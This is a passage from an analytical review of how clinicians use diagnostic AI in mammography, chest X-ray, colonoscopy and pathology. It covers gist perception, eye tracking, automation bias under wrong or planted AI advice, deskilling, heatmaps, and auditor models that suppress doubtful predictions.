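Researchers study this early judgement, or gist, by showing radiologists a mammogram too briefly for them to search it. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested 23 radiologists this way. Each radiologist looked at a cross in the middle of a screen, then saw a mammogram of one breast for half a second. A white shape then covered the same area to interrupt further visual processing. The radiologist then rated the image, with no time limit, from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal).

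There were 200 images in five groups of 40. One group came from healthy women who still had no cancer two years later. The other four came from women who had cancer or later developed it:

- the breast with the cancer
- the healthy breast on the other side
- an earlier mammogram that readers had cleared, although a sign of cancer was visible in hindsight
- an earlier mammogram with no visible sign, even in hindsight

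Brennan and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to compare each of these four groups with the normal images. The AUC is the chance that a radiologist gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen image from the cancer group than to a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

The median AUC was 0.81 for visible cancers and about 0.65 for both the healthy opposite breasts and the earlier mammograms with a visible sign. For the earlier mammograms with no visible sign, it was 0.555. If a typical radiologist saw 100 pairs, each containing one of these mammograms and a normal one, they would rate the normal one lower 55 or 56 times. Twenty of the 23 radiologists scored above 0.5 on this comparison, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but the signal is far too weak to be much use in assessing an individual woman. Brennan and colleagues also checked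 whether a few odd images had produced the result, and it held when they left out the two with the highest ratings. Breast density, which is itself a risk factor for cancer, did not differ significantly between the groups.

The radiologists were probably doing more than catching a lucky glimpse of a tumour. In an earlier experiment by Karla Evans and colleagues, radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones after a brief look, but did no better than chance at marking the abnormality on an outline of the breast. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, describe further experiments in which radiologists beat chance on patches of breast tissue that did not include the tumour. Blurring the images removed most of this ability, but removing the coarse structure and keeping the fine detail hardly affected it. The cue therefore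 seems to be in the fine texture across the breast, although nobody has identified it.

This is tacit knowledge in a strict sense, because the radiologists could not point to the part of the image that bothered them. Something similar may happen in clinics. Brennan and colleagues cite research on women who were recalled because radiologists felt that something was wrong but could not say where. Over the next three to ten years, these women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop large, aggressive cancers as women who were not recalled.

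### How far to trust a first impression

If gist, a radiologist's first impression of an image, were dependable, radiologists would mostly agree about which images look abnormal. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) had 39 radiologists rate 160 mammograms after half-second views, and again at least a month later. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the images rather than from differences between raters or from chance.

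Agreement between radiologists was low, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.37). Radiologists agreed better with their own earlier ratings, but only 13 of the 39 reached an ICC of 0.6, a common minimum standard in research, and none reached 0.75, which counts as good. About a third of the radiologists were better at the task and more consistent than the rest, but still not reliable. Gandomkar and colleagues advise radiologists to keep searching when nothing strikes them at first, because the lack of an initial impression of abnormality does not reliably mean that the breast is normal.

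Screening offers little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for trustworthy intuition, which may be why even experienced readers' first impressions are so inconsistent.

Looking for longer does not seem to strengthen or weaken the first impression. In Raat and colleagues' study, 16 radiologists saw the mammograms for half a second, while 11 others could look for as long as they liked but were told to report a first impression and not to search. Neither group did consistently better. This is weak evidence of no difference, because the groups were small, took part a year apart and saw partly different sets of images.

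A proper search adds much more. Raat and colleagues express performance as d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which combines sensitivity and specificity:

$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) - z(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In earlier experiments, radiologists reached a d′ of about 1 after seeing mammograms for a quarter of a second, and 1.9 when they could examine them freely. For a reader whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, both rise from 69% to 83%. So an AI system that leads readers to search less could do real harm unless it makes up for what they no longer find.

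### Does gist add anything to an AI score?

Software and gist might complement each other if they draw on different information. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, first compared gist with ordinary reading by having 19 radiologists rate 60 cases both after a glimpse and after a full examination. The radiologists who did best at a glimpse did not reliably do best in the full examination. Among the cancers, the two sets of ratings were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Multiplying each radiologist's two ratings together raised the AUC by about 3% on average and lowered it for only two of the 19.

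In a second experiment, 53 radiologists rated 80 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer, after viewing each for half a second. The researchers combined these ratings with the score of a deep-learning tool that was state of the art at the time. The AUC was 0.79 for the tool alone, 0.76 for the radiologists' average rating, and 0.88 for the two combined.

No clinic could have 53 radiologists glance at each mammogram, and averaging so many ratings removes much of the inconsistency that makes gist unreliable. When the tool was combined with one radiologist's ratings at a time, the combination beat the tool alone for 34 of the 53, and the average gain was under 3%. For some radiologists, the combination did worse than the tool alone, by as much as 6%. Even the main result is uncertain because there were only 20 cancers, and the confidence intervals overlap, at 0.63 to 0.89 for the tool alone and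 0.79 to 0.94 for the combination. The experiment is decent evidence that gist contained information this tool had missed, but a newer system that is better at using texture from the whole image might already detect it.

### Where readers look when they have AI

In 2025, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues reported in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* how a current AI system changed the way radiologists search images. Twelve radiologists from ten institutions read screening examinations from 150 women with and without the system. Half of the women had breast cancer. The system scored each suspicious region from 1 to 100. A camera in front of the screen tracked the radiologists' fixations, the pauses when the eyes rest on one spot.

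| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

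Experts search images selectively. Even without AI, the readers looked directly at only about a tenth of the breast and saw the rest less sharply in peripheral vision. With AI, the area they looked at directly shrank by about a seventh, and they spent an extra second on the lesion. They did not reach the lesion sooner, possibly because they had to turn on the AI markers themselves and had often found it by then.

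Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search, and the higher AUC supports this view. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), lead author Jessie Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured radiologists and high ones prompted a second, more careful look. But the averages come from cases in which the AI was presumably right most of the time. If it misses a cancer, a reader who trusts it spends less effort on the part of the breast that needs it. Gommers acknowledges that over-reliance could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk of wrong AI information relatively low because such systems have performed as well as radiologists in several studies.

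AI does not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study with three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The radiologists read every X-ray once with boxes around suspicious areas and once without. They believed the boxes came from an AI system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, but the researchers had arranged the boxes to produce those figures, with planted errors on features often mistaken for a tumour, such as overlapping ribs.

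On the 96 X-rays with a correct box, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer than they did without the box. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Gommers and colleagues found the opposite change in coverage. The images and tasks differ, so both results may be right. However, all three radiologists read with the boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have been slower and more thorough with the boxes because the task was new.

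The radiologists also varied greatly in how much they relied on the boxes. One was right on 99% of the X-rays with a correct box, compared with 82% of the same X-rays without boxes. On 12 X-rays that had a lesion but were given no box, this radiologist found 2 lesions, after finding 8 in the earlier session without boxes. On 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, the radiologist correctly cleared 2, compared with 7 without boxes. The other two radiologists did about as well on these X-rays with boxes as without. The radiologist who relied on the boxes also read fastest and covered the least of the lungs in both sessions, but one person is too few to generalize from. Matsumoto and colleagues analysed eye movements only for correct boxes, so their study can't show how that radiologist searched when a box was missing.

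### When the AI system misses the cancer

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham chose cases that would show this. They recruited ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial system from Lunit. The system scored suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marked any that scored at least 10. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases, raised a false alarm in another 14, correctly marked a cancer in 26, and correctly marked nothing in the remaining 6, which came from healthy women.

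For the 14 cancers that the AI system had missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader went from finding ten of these cancers to finding five or six. For the 14 healthy women with false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Both changes were statistically significant. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's news report on the full paper (*Radiology*, July 2026), gives p-values of 0.002 and 0.004.

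The British CAD study of 2004 found a similar loss on unmarked cancers, but it compared two groups of readers, whereas Taib and colleagues compared readers with themselves. Long experience evidently did not protect Taib's readers. Similarly, in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez, even very experienced readers followed wrong AI advice.

The result for false alarms is stranger, because readers recalled fewer of the healthy women the AI system flagged. If they had simply followed the system, they would have recalled more of these women, and specificity would have fallen.

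The scores may explain part of this. AuntMinnie shows one healthy woman's mammograms, on which the AI system displayed three prompts with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Without AI, six of the ten readers marked an area for recall, and with AI only two did. Taib and colleagues counted such cases as false alarms because the scores passed the threshold of 10. But a reader worried about a shadow may well take a score of 35 out of 100 as a sign that it is probably harmless.

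The fixed order of the two rounds is another possible explanation. All the readers worked without AI first, so anything else that changed in the six weeks between rounds would look like an effect of AI. They might have remembered some cases, or become warier of recalling women after a first round with an unusual number of suspicious mammograms. Recalls fell by 32 percentage points for the missed cancers and by 18 points for the false alarms. If a general reluctance to recall accounted for 18 points in both groups, only 14 points would be attributable to AI's failure to mark the cancer. This calculation is crude because it subtracts medians from different sets of cases, and AI itself could have caused the reluctance. Half the readers should have started with AI, which would have shown how much of the change came from the order.

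*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), an article for radiologists, is too generous in concluding that readers handled the false alarms well and maintained "good specificity". Specificity was 39%, which means the typical reader still recalled about six in ten of these healthy women, down from about eight in ten without AI. The test was also far from normal practice. The mammograms were clearly difficult, the AI system was wrong in nearly half the cases, and Hall reports that the readers had little previous experience with such systems. The study shows that a missed prompt can probably mislead experienced readers, but the 32-point drop can't be used to predict how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

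### Looking less or judging differently

The eye-tracking data should help explain the loss. On cancers that the AI system had missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). Their fixations were also slightly shorter with AI in one group of cases (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), but accounts of the study differ on which group. The conference abstract reports the shorter fixations for false alarms, as does a passage that Hall quotes from the *Radiology* paper, with the interpretation that readers gave false prompts a "quicker, more superficial review". AuntMinnie reports them for missed cancers, almost certainly by mistake.

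The mistake makes a simple explanation, reduced search effort, look stronger than it is. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that readers fixated less often and for less time on the cases with cancer, and that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". Taib, whom Hall quotes, also attributes the undetected lesions to reduced search effort. If the shorter fixations belong to the false alarms, the remaining evidence for this explanation is the small drop in the fixation rate.

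That drop is about 6%, whereas sensitivity fell by 45% of its original value. Cases without any prompts took a median of 25 seconds to read. Over 25 seconds, the two rates give

$$0.47 \times 25 = 11.8 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.44 \times 25 = 11.0$$

fixations, a difference of less than one. Reduced search could still explain the whole loss if the missing fixation was usually the one that would have landed on the cancer. But readers who cut their search short at random would mostly skip normal tissue.

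Readers might skip the cancer more often if they had already noticed it. Suppose a reader notices a faint distortion, moves on, and would normally return to it. If the AI system shows no prompt there, the reader may decide that a second look is unnecessary. The camera would record slightly fewer fixations, but the reader's judgement would have changed first. This combines the two explanations proposed in the CAD research, stopping early and reinterpreting what one has seen. It would be difficult to separate them using an average fixation rate.

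*Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* cites work by Harold Kundel and colleagues, who found that radiologists also sometimes failed to report cancers on which their eyes had rested. Researchers therefore divide misses into search errors, where the eyes never reach the lesion; recognition errors, where they rest on it too briefly; and decision errors, where the reader examines it and dismisses it. Gommers and colleagues made this division for the cancers in their study. The same division would be much more informative than the fixation rate for the 14 cancers in the Nottingham study. It would also show whether readers would benefit from finishing their search before they look at the prompts, since doing so might prevent search errors but would do much less to prevent decision errors.

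The fixation rate is also a rough measure. People normally move their eyes about three times a second, so a rate below 0.5 presumably leaves out brief glances or counts only certain areas of the image. The rate might therefore not show a larger change in how the readers searched.

Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set their thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding more prompts, because reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no prompts to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. A lower threshold produces more prompts, so these aims conflict unless the software improves. More prompts on healthy mammograms would also make the absence of prompts more reassuring to readers, as with CAD.

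In an editorial on the study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna worries that radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine has made it worse. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. These tests would detect a decline without relying on radiologists to notice it, but they would not help radiologists catch an individual cancer that the system misses.

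### Whether unaided skill declines

Gommers, Matsumoto and Taib all compared each person's performance with and without AI over a few sessions. Over months or years, AI might also change how well people work without it. It could train them by repeatedly pointing out what they missed, or weaken their skills because they no longer practise finding things alone.

The best-known evidence of a loss comes from colonoscopy in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for polyps, growths on the lining of the large bowel. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected polyps on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination.

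*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that endoscopists performed without AI before and after AI became available at their centres. According to Sánchez, 19 endoscopists performed 795 such colonoscopies before AI arrived and 648 afterwards, and the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If every examination is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of any real effect is very uncertain.

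Something other than AI might have caused the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. One of Osmani's concerns was that the centres performed many more colonoscopies after AI arrived, so endoscopists may have been more tired or rushed. The patients before and after were also different. Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same period, which would have helped detect such changes.

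The period after AI arrived also lasted only three months, which is a short time for an experienced endoscopist to forget what a polyp looks like, but habits can change faster. Someone used to seeing a marker on the screen might scan the bowel wall less actively when working without AI. This would also lower the detection rate, but it might be easier to reverse than a true loss of skill.

Endoscopists who can no longer find polyps without AI cannot supervise it well, and this matters even if AI is always available and finds more cancers overall. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in London raises the objection "who cares if more cancer is identified", and answers that a flawed system could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

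A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which the Norwegian quality registry uses in place of the adenoma detection rate.

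| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last, but there was no clear lasting gain or loss. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Several inexperienced endoscopists with low detection rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average for that phase (36.3%) and made it look as though some of the gain had lasted. For the experienced endoscopists, the corresponding odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12).

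The fall in Poland from 28.4% to 22.4% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below both Norwegian intervals. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a loss as large as Poland's, but a smaller loss remains possible. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues had the stronger design because they planned the trial in advance and followed the same endoscopists through all three phases. However, they had no comparison group that never used AI. The experienced endoscopists also gained nothing from AI while using it, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

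Neither study covers people who learn with AI from the start and may never develop the unaided skill. The limited evidence on them is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with AI and those trained conventionally, and the AI-trained group did better on measures of quality. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so ordinary differences in talent or teaching could easily have produced the result.

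## Tests with deliberately wrong AI advice

A good AI system seldom gives wrong advice, so it is hard to observe how clinicians respond when it does. In breast screening, where cancer is rare, a reader using a system that missed one cancer in ten would see a missed cancer only about once in 2,000 examinations. Taib's group in Nottingham dealt with this by collecting cases that a commercial system had misjudged. Other researchers choose cases in which a biopsy or later scan has confirmed the right answer, write wrong advice for some of them, and tell clinicians that it came from an AI system. A few dozen cases can be enough for a study with planted errors.

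To measure the harm from wrong AI advice, researchers need to know how clinicians answer without advice. If researchers only compare cases with wrong advice to cases with right advice, the difference combines the harm from the wrong advice with the benefit from the right advice.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising findings on breast images. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

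| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years in the job on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI's suggestions were right, they did barely better than the beginners. They did clearly better only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then they chose the wrong category more often than the right one. A department whose AI system was nearly always right would therefore have trouble telling from its results which radiologists could manage without it.

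The direction of the error also mattered. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. In a clinic, this would tend to lead to unnecessary tests, which are commission errors.

These figures do not measure how often the radiologists followed the wrong suggestions. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose a wrong category. Choosing a category next to the correct one is also a smaller mistake than missing a cancer, and sometimes makes little difference to what happens to the patient.

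### What the error rate does to the total

Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 is an error rate of 30%. To see what a more reliable system would do, let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong. For the very experienced radiologists,

$$\text{overall accuracy} = (1 - e) \times 82.3\% + e \times 45.5\%$$

This gives about 71% at an error rate of 30% and about 80% at 5%. The inexperienced radiologists would gain more from a reliable system, going from about 62% to 77%.

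Neither total shows whether the radiologists would have done better alone, because the experiment had no unaided readings. If the very experienced radiologists would have been right 75% of the time without AI, a system that errs in 30% of cases would lower their accuracy, one that errs in 5% would raise it, and one that errs in about 20% would leave it unchanged. The first two systems would both lower their accuracy if it was 82% without AI, and both raise it if it was 65%.

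The formula also assumes that radiologists treat wrong suggestions the same way no matter how rare they are. If they trust a more reliable system more, the 45.5% could be lower in practice.

### Giving one's own answer first

A newer experiment did include unaided readings. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan published it in 2026, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes it. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing the parts of the image that most influenced the system's output. In 30% of cases, the researchers made the AI system's recommendation wrong but plausible by moving it one category, and they did not tell the radiologists.

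That makes 60 altered recommendations for each of six radiologists, or 360 readings per session. In half of these, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding (AI-first), and they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). In the other half, they read the images before seeing the recommendation (AI-second), and they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

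Pesapane's team calls these changes anchoring, although the radiologist's own answer came first. They are closer to Goddard's negative consultations.

Reading the case before seeing the AI's advice seems to have offered little protection, but the two percentages measure different things. Some AI-first readings would have been wrong even without AI, since the radiologists' unaided accuracy on unaltered cases was 86.2%. An AI-second reading could count only if the radiologist's first answer was right. If first answers were also right in about 86% of the altered cases, roughly 155 were correct, and the radiologists abandoned 61 of those, or 39%.

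*If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, with 19 radiologists, that is more favourable to reading first. Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI output agreed with it less often than those who saw it together with the X-ray. They took no longer, but found the output less useful. Less agreement is an improvement only if the rejected advice was wrong, and it could equally mean that they relied on the AI too little.

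Bach and colleagues interviewed Danish eye doctors and showed six of them a prototype with three safeguards, including a step in which they had to justify their decision. The doctors recognised the danger of anchoring, but many worried that the extra steps would slow them down, and they disagreed about whether their diagnoses would improve. Pesapane's team still recommends that radiologists do a first reading without AI and record their impression in writing.

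### Why heatmaps helped in one experiment and hardly in another

Heatmaps made a larger difference than reading order in the Milan experiment. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed wrong advice in 17.8% of AI-first readings and switched to a wrong answer in 17.2% of AI-second readings, about half the rates without them. The effect is smaller in the researchers' statistical model, with an odds ratio of 0.56 for AI-first readings, compared with 0.38 from the raw counts.

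Heatmaps helped the least experienced radiologists most, cutting the share of AI-first readings in which they followed wrong advice from 41.7% to 20.0%. Without heatmaps, the most experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 30.0% of these readings. However, each experience group had only two people, and the gap between 41.7% and 30.0% is seven readings out of 60.

Explanations had much less effect in an American experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They gave clinicians written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient could have more than one. They assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from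 a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model, whose errors followed a consistent pattern. The experiment randomly assigned 457 clinicians, according to McKnight's Senior Living, an American trade publication. Half of them also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps of the chest X-ray.

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it to 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The loss was about a fifth smaller with heatmaps, but this difference was not statistically significant.

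Because Jabbour's team measured unaided accuracy, it is possible to estimate when AI does more harm than good. Suppose a hospital's model is biased for some patients and otherwise works like the standard one. Without heatmaps, the gain of 2.9 points and the loss of 11.3 points balance when the bias affects

$$\frac{2.9}{2.9 + 11.3} = 20\%$$

of cases. With heatmaps, the corresponding figure is 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or 33%. The heatmaps may therefore have been of some use even though they did not make the clinicians safe from biased predictions, but the uncertainty in the underlying numbers is too large to rely on the difference.

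The two experiments may disagree partly because the tasks differed. The Milan radiologists were specialists judging an image, and the heatmap covered that image. If the colour lay over tissue that looked normal, they could see that something was wrong. Jabbour's clinicians had to combine an X-ray with a medical history and blood tests. A patch of colour on the lungs shows where the model found its evidence, but not whether that evidence points to pneumonia or heart failure. The results in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* fit this account. In two preregistered experiments on visual inspection, experts made better decisions with heatmaps than with unexplained predictions.

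Yet Dratsch's supposed AI system also displayed a heatmap, which radiologists could turn off. When the system's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists still chose the wrong category in four out of five cases. Using heatmaps in an image-reading task is evidently not enough to protect radiologists from wrong advice.

The planted errors in Milan may have been easier to catch than genuine ones. The researchers changed the AI system's recommended category. If they left the heatmap unchanged, a radiologist might have noticed that the colours did not fit the recommendation. When a system makes a genuine mistake, the heatmap and the recommendation come from the same faulty calculation, so they are more likely to agree.

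The order of the sessions is a more serious problem. The Milan radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, on their third reading of the same 200 examinations. They had already used the system for a session in which it was wrong in at least 30% of cases, and may have learned to distrust it. Jabbour's team decided at random who would see heatmaps, so prior experience of the system can't explain the difference between its groups. The team also tested 457 clinicians rather than six. Its result is the better evidence on whether explanations protect clinicians in general. The Milan result is a good reason to run a randomised trial of heatmaps with radiologists.

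### Ten seconds per sample

In an editorial on Jabbour's experiment, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues warned that time pressure would probably make automation bias worse. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with the 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. For half of the samples, the experts had a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI system rather than planting errors. The system was very accurate on about half of the image patches and made substantial errors on the rest.

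Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells in a sample for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. If a pathologist puts a sample above 25% when it is really below, the laboratory may run a genetic test that misses a mutation. In 67 of 560 estimates, an expert who had been on the other side of the threshold without AI moved to the AI system's side. The move was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, so these switches slightly reduced the number of correct decisions, even though the average estimate was closer to the truth with AI.

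Of the 38 wrong switches, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without. Errors averaged 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but this difference could easily be chance. It is less than one and a half standard errors, because each group has only 19 estimates and they vary widely.

The evidence that time pressure increased reliance is better. The experts' average on a version of the weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This increase may have been reasonable, because someone with only ten seconds to look makes a less reliable estimate and has good reason to give more weight to another one. The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points without AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with AI.

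More experienced experts relied less on the AI system. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, and experts were more confident with AI than without it. Agreement with the system may have reassured them. If so, how certain experts feel would be a poor guide to whether they are relying on the system too much.

A countdown on a website also imperfectly reproduces the time pressure of a busy laboratory. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting, so a pathologist can spend longer on a difficult one.

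### Keeping or deleting the AI result

Dratsch suggested that clinicians would resist wrong advice better if they felt accountable for their decisions. But accountability might have the opposite effect if a hospital keeps the AI output on file. If a radiologist overrules the system and is wrong, there is a record that they ignored a correct warning.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to read 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists read all the X-rays four times, at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, an experimenter read out a result for each X-ray, "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from a different AI program in each session. The researchers had chosen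 these results themselves and used the same ones in all three sessions. They gave wrong results for 12 patients, "normal" for four with cancer and "abnormal" for eight without it.

In one session, the experimenter told the radiologists that the hospital would keep the AI results, and in another that it would delete them. In the last session, the experimenter again said the hospital would keep the results, and the program also drew a box around any area it flagged as suspicious. The table shows the radiologists' errors for the 12 patients whose AI results were wrong.

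| | No AI | Results kept | Results deleted | Results kept, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Healthy patients sent for CT | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Without AI, the radiologists almost always recommended a scan for the four patients with cancer. When the AI wrongly called these patients' X-rays normal, the radiologists missed the cancer a fifth to a third of the time. Wrong advice also raised the rate of unnecessary scans. That rate was already high without AI, which suggests that the researchers chose healthy patients whose X-rays were hard to identify as normal.

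The effect of deleting the results is much less certain. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one of their six radiologists, who had partly seen through the cover story. With five radiologists and eight healthy patients, each session had 40 relevant readings, so the fall from 86.0% to 80.5% amounts to about two readings. That fall was statistically significant (p = 0.03) in a model that accounted for repeated readings by the same radiologists, but the fall in missed cancers was not (p = 0.13).

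Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes (p = 0.04), which is odd because the program drew no box on the X-rays it called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort that they could then put into the X-rays without boxes. But the session with boxes always came last, as in Milan, so familiarity with the X-rays could also explain the result.

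The experiment may also understate the effect of keeping a record, because the radiologists knew they were in a study and could not be sued over a missed cancer. But a hospital that deleted AI results could not later find out how often the system had been wrong and how often its radiologists had followed it.

### When the AI system withholds its answer

A more direct remedy is to keep doubtful output from reaching the clinician. Wang and colleagues published a study of this idea in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2023. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's results as promising but notes that it did not assess how well clinicians and AI performed together.

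Brown and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a simulation based on hospital records. They trained a second model, the auditor, to predict when the main model was likely to be wrong or uncertain, and hid the main model's predictions in those cases. The simulated clinicians followed fixed rules. They always accepted a warning about patients who were elderly, took many drugs, had several chronic conditions or had come in with a severe complaint. They accepted one warning in five for everyone else, and never accepted reassurance about any patient.

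Hiding some of the AI model's predictions helped when clinicians were better at the task than the model, but not when the model was better. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, clinicians' discharge decisions predicted which emergency patients would return within 30 days better than the model did, with an AUC of 0.905 against 0.814. When the simulated clinicians saw every prediction, their AUC fell to 0.814, and hiding the doubtful ones brought it back to between 0.905 and 0.914. At triage, where staff decide how urgently a patient needs care, the model was better than the clinicians (0.868 against 0.772). Showing every prediction gave 0.796, and hiding some gave at most 0.784. An auditor that hides bad advice also hides some good advice, which does more harm when the model is more accurate than the clinician.

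All of these results rest on the assumption that a clinician who gets no prediction decides exactly as if the AI system did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, with 259 clinicians and the same task of diagnosing respiratory failure. Each clinician assessed three cases without AI and six with it. For every patient, the AI model gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. Of the 135 scores, the researchers selected 28 that were mostly wrong. One group of clinicians saw these scores. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead, after answering a question that checked they understood it. The table shows the results for the diagnoses that these 28 scores covered.

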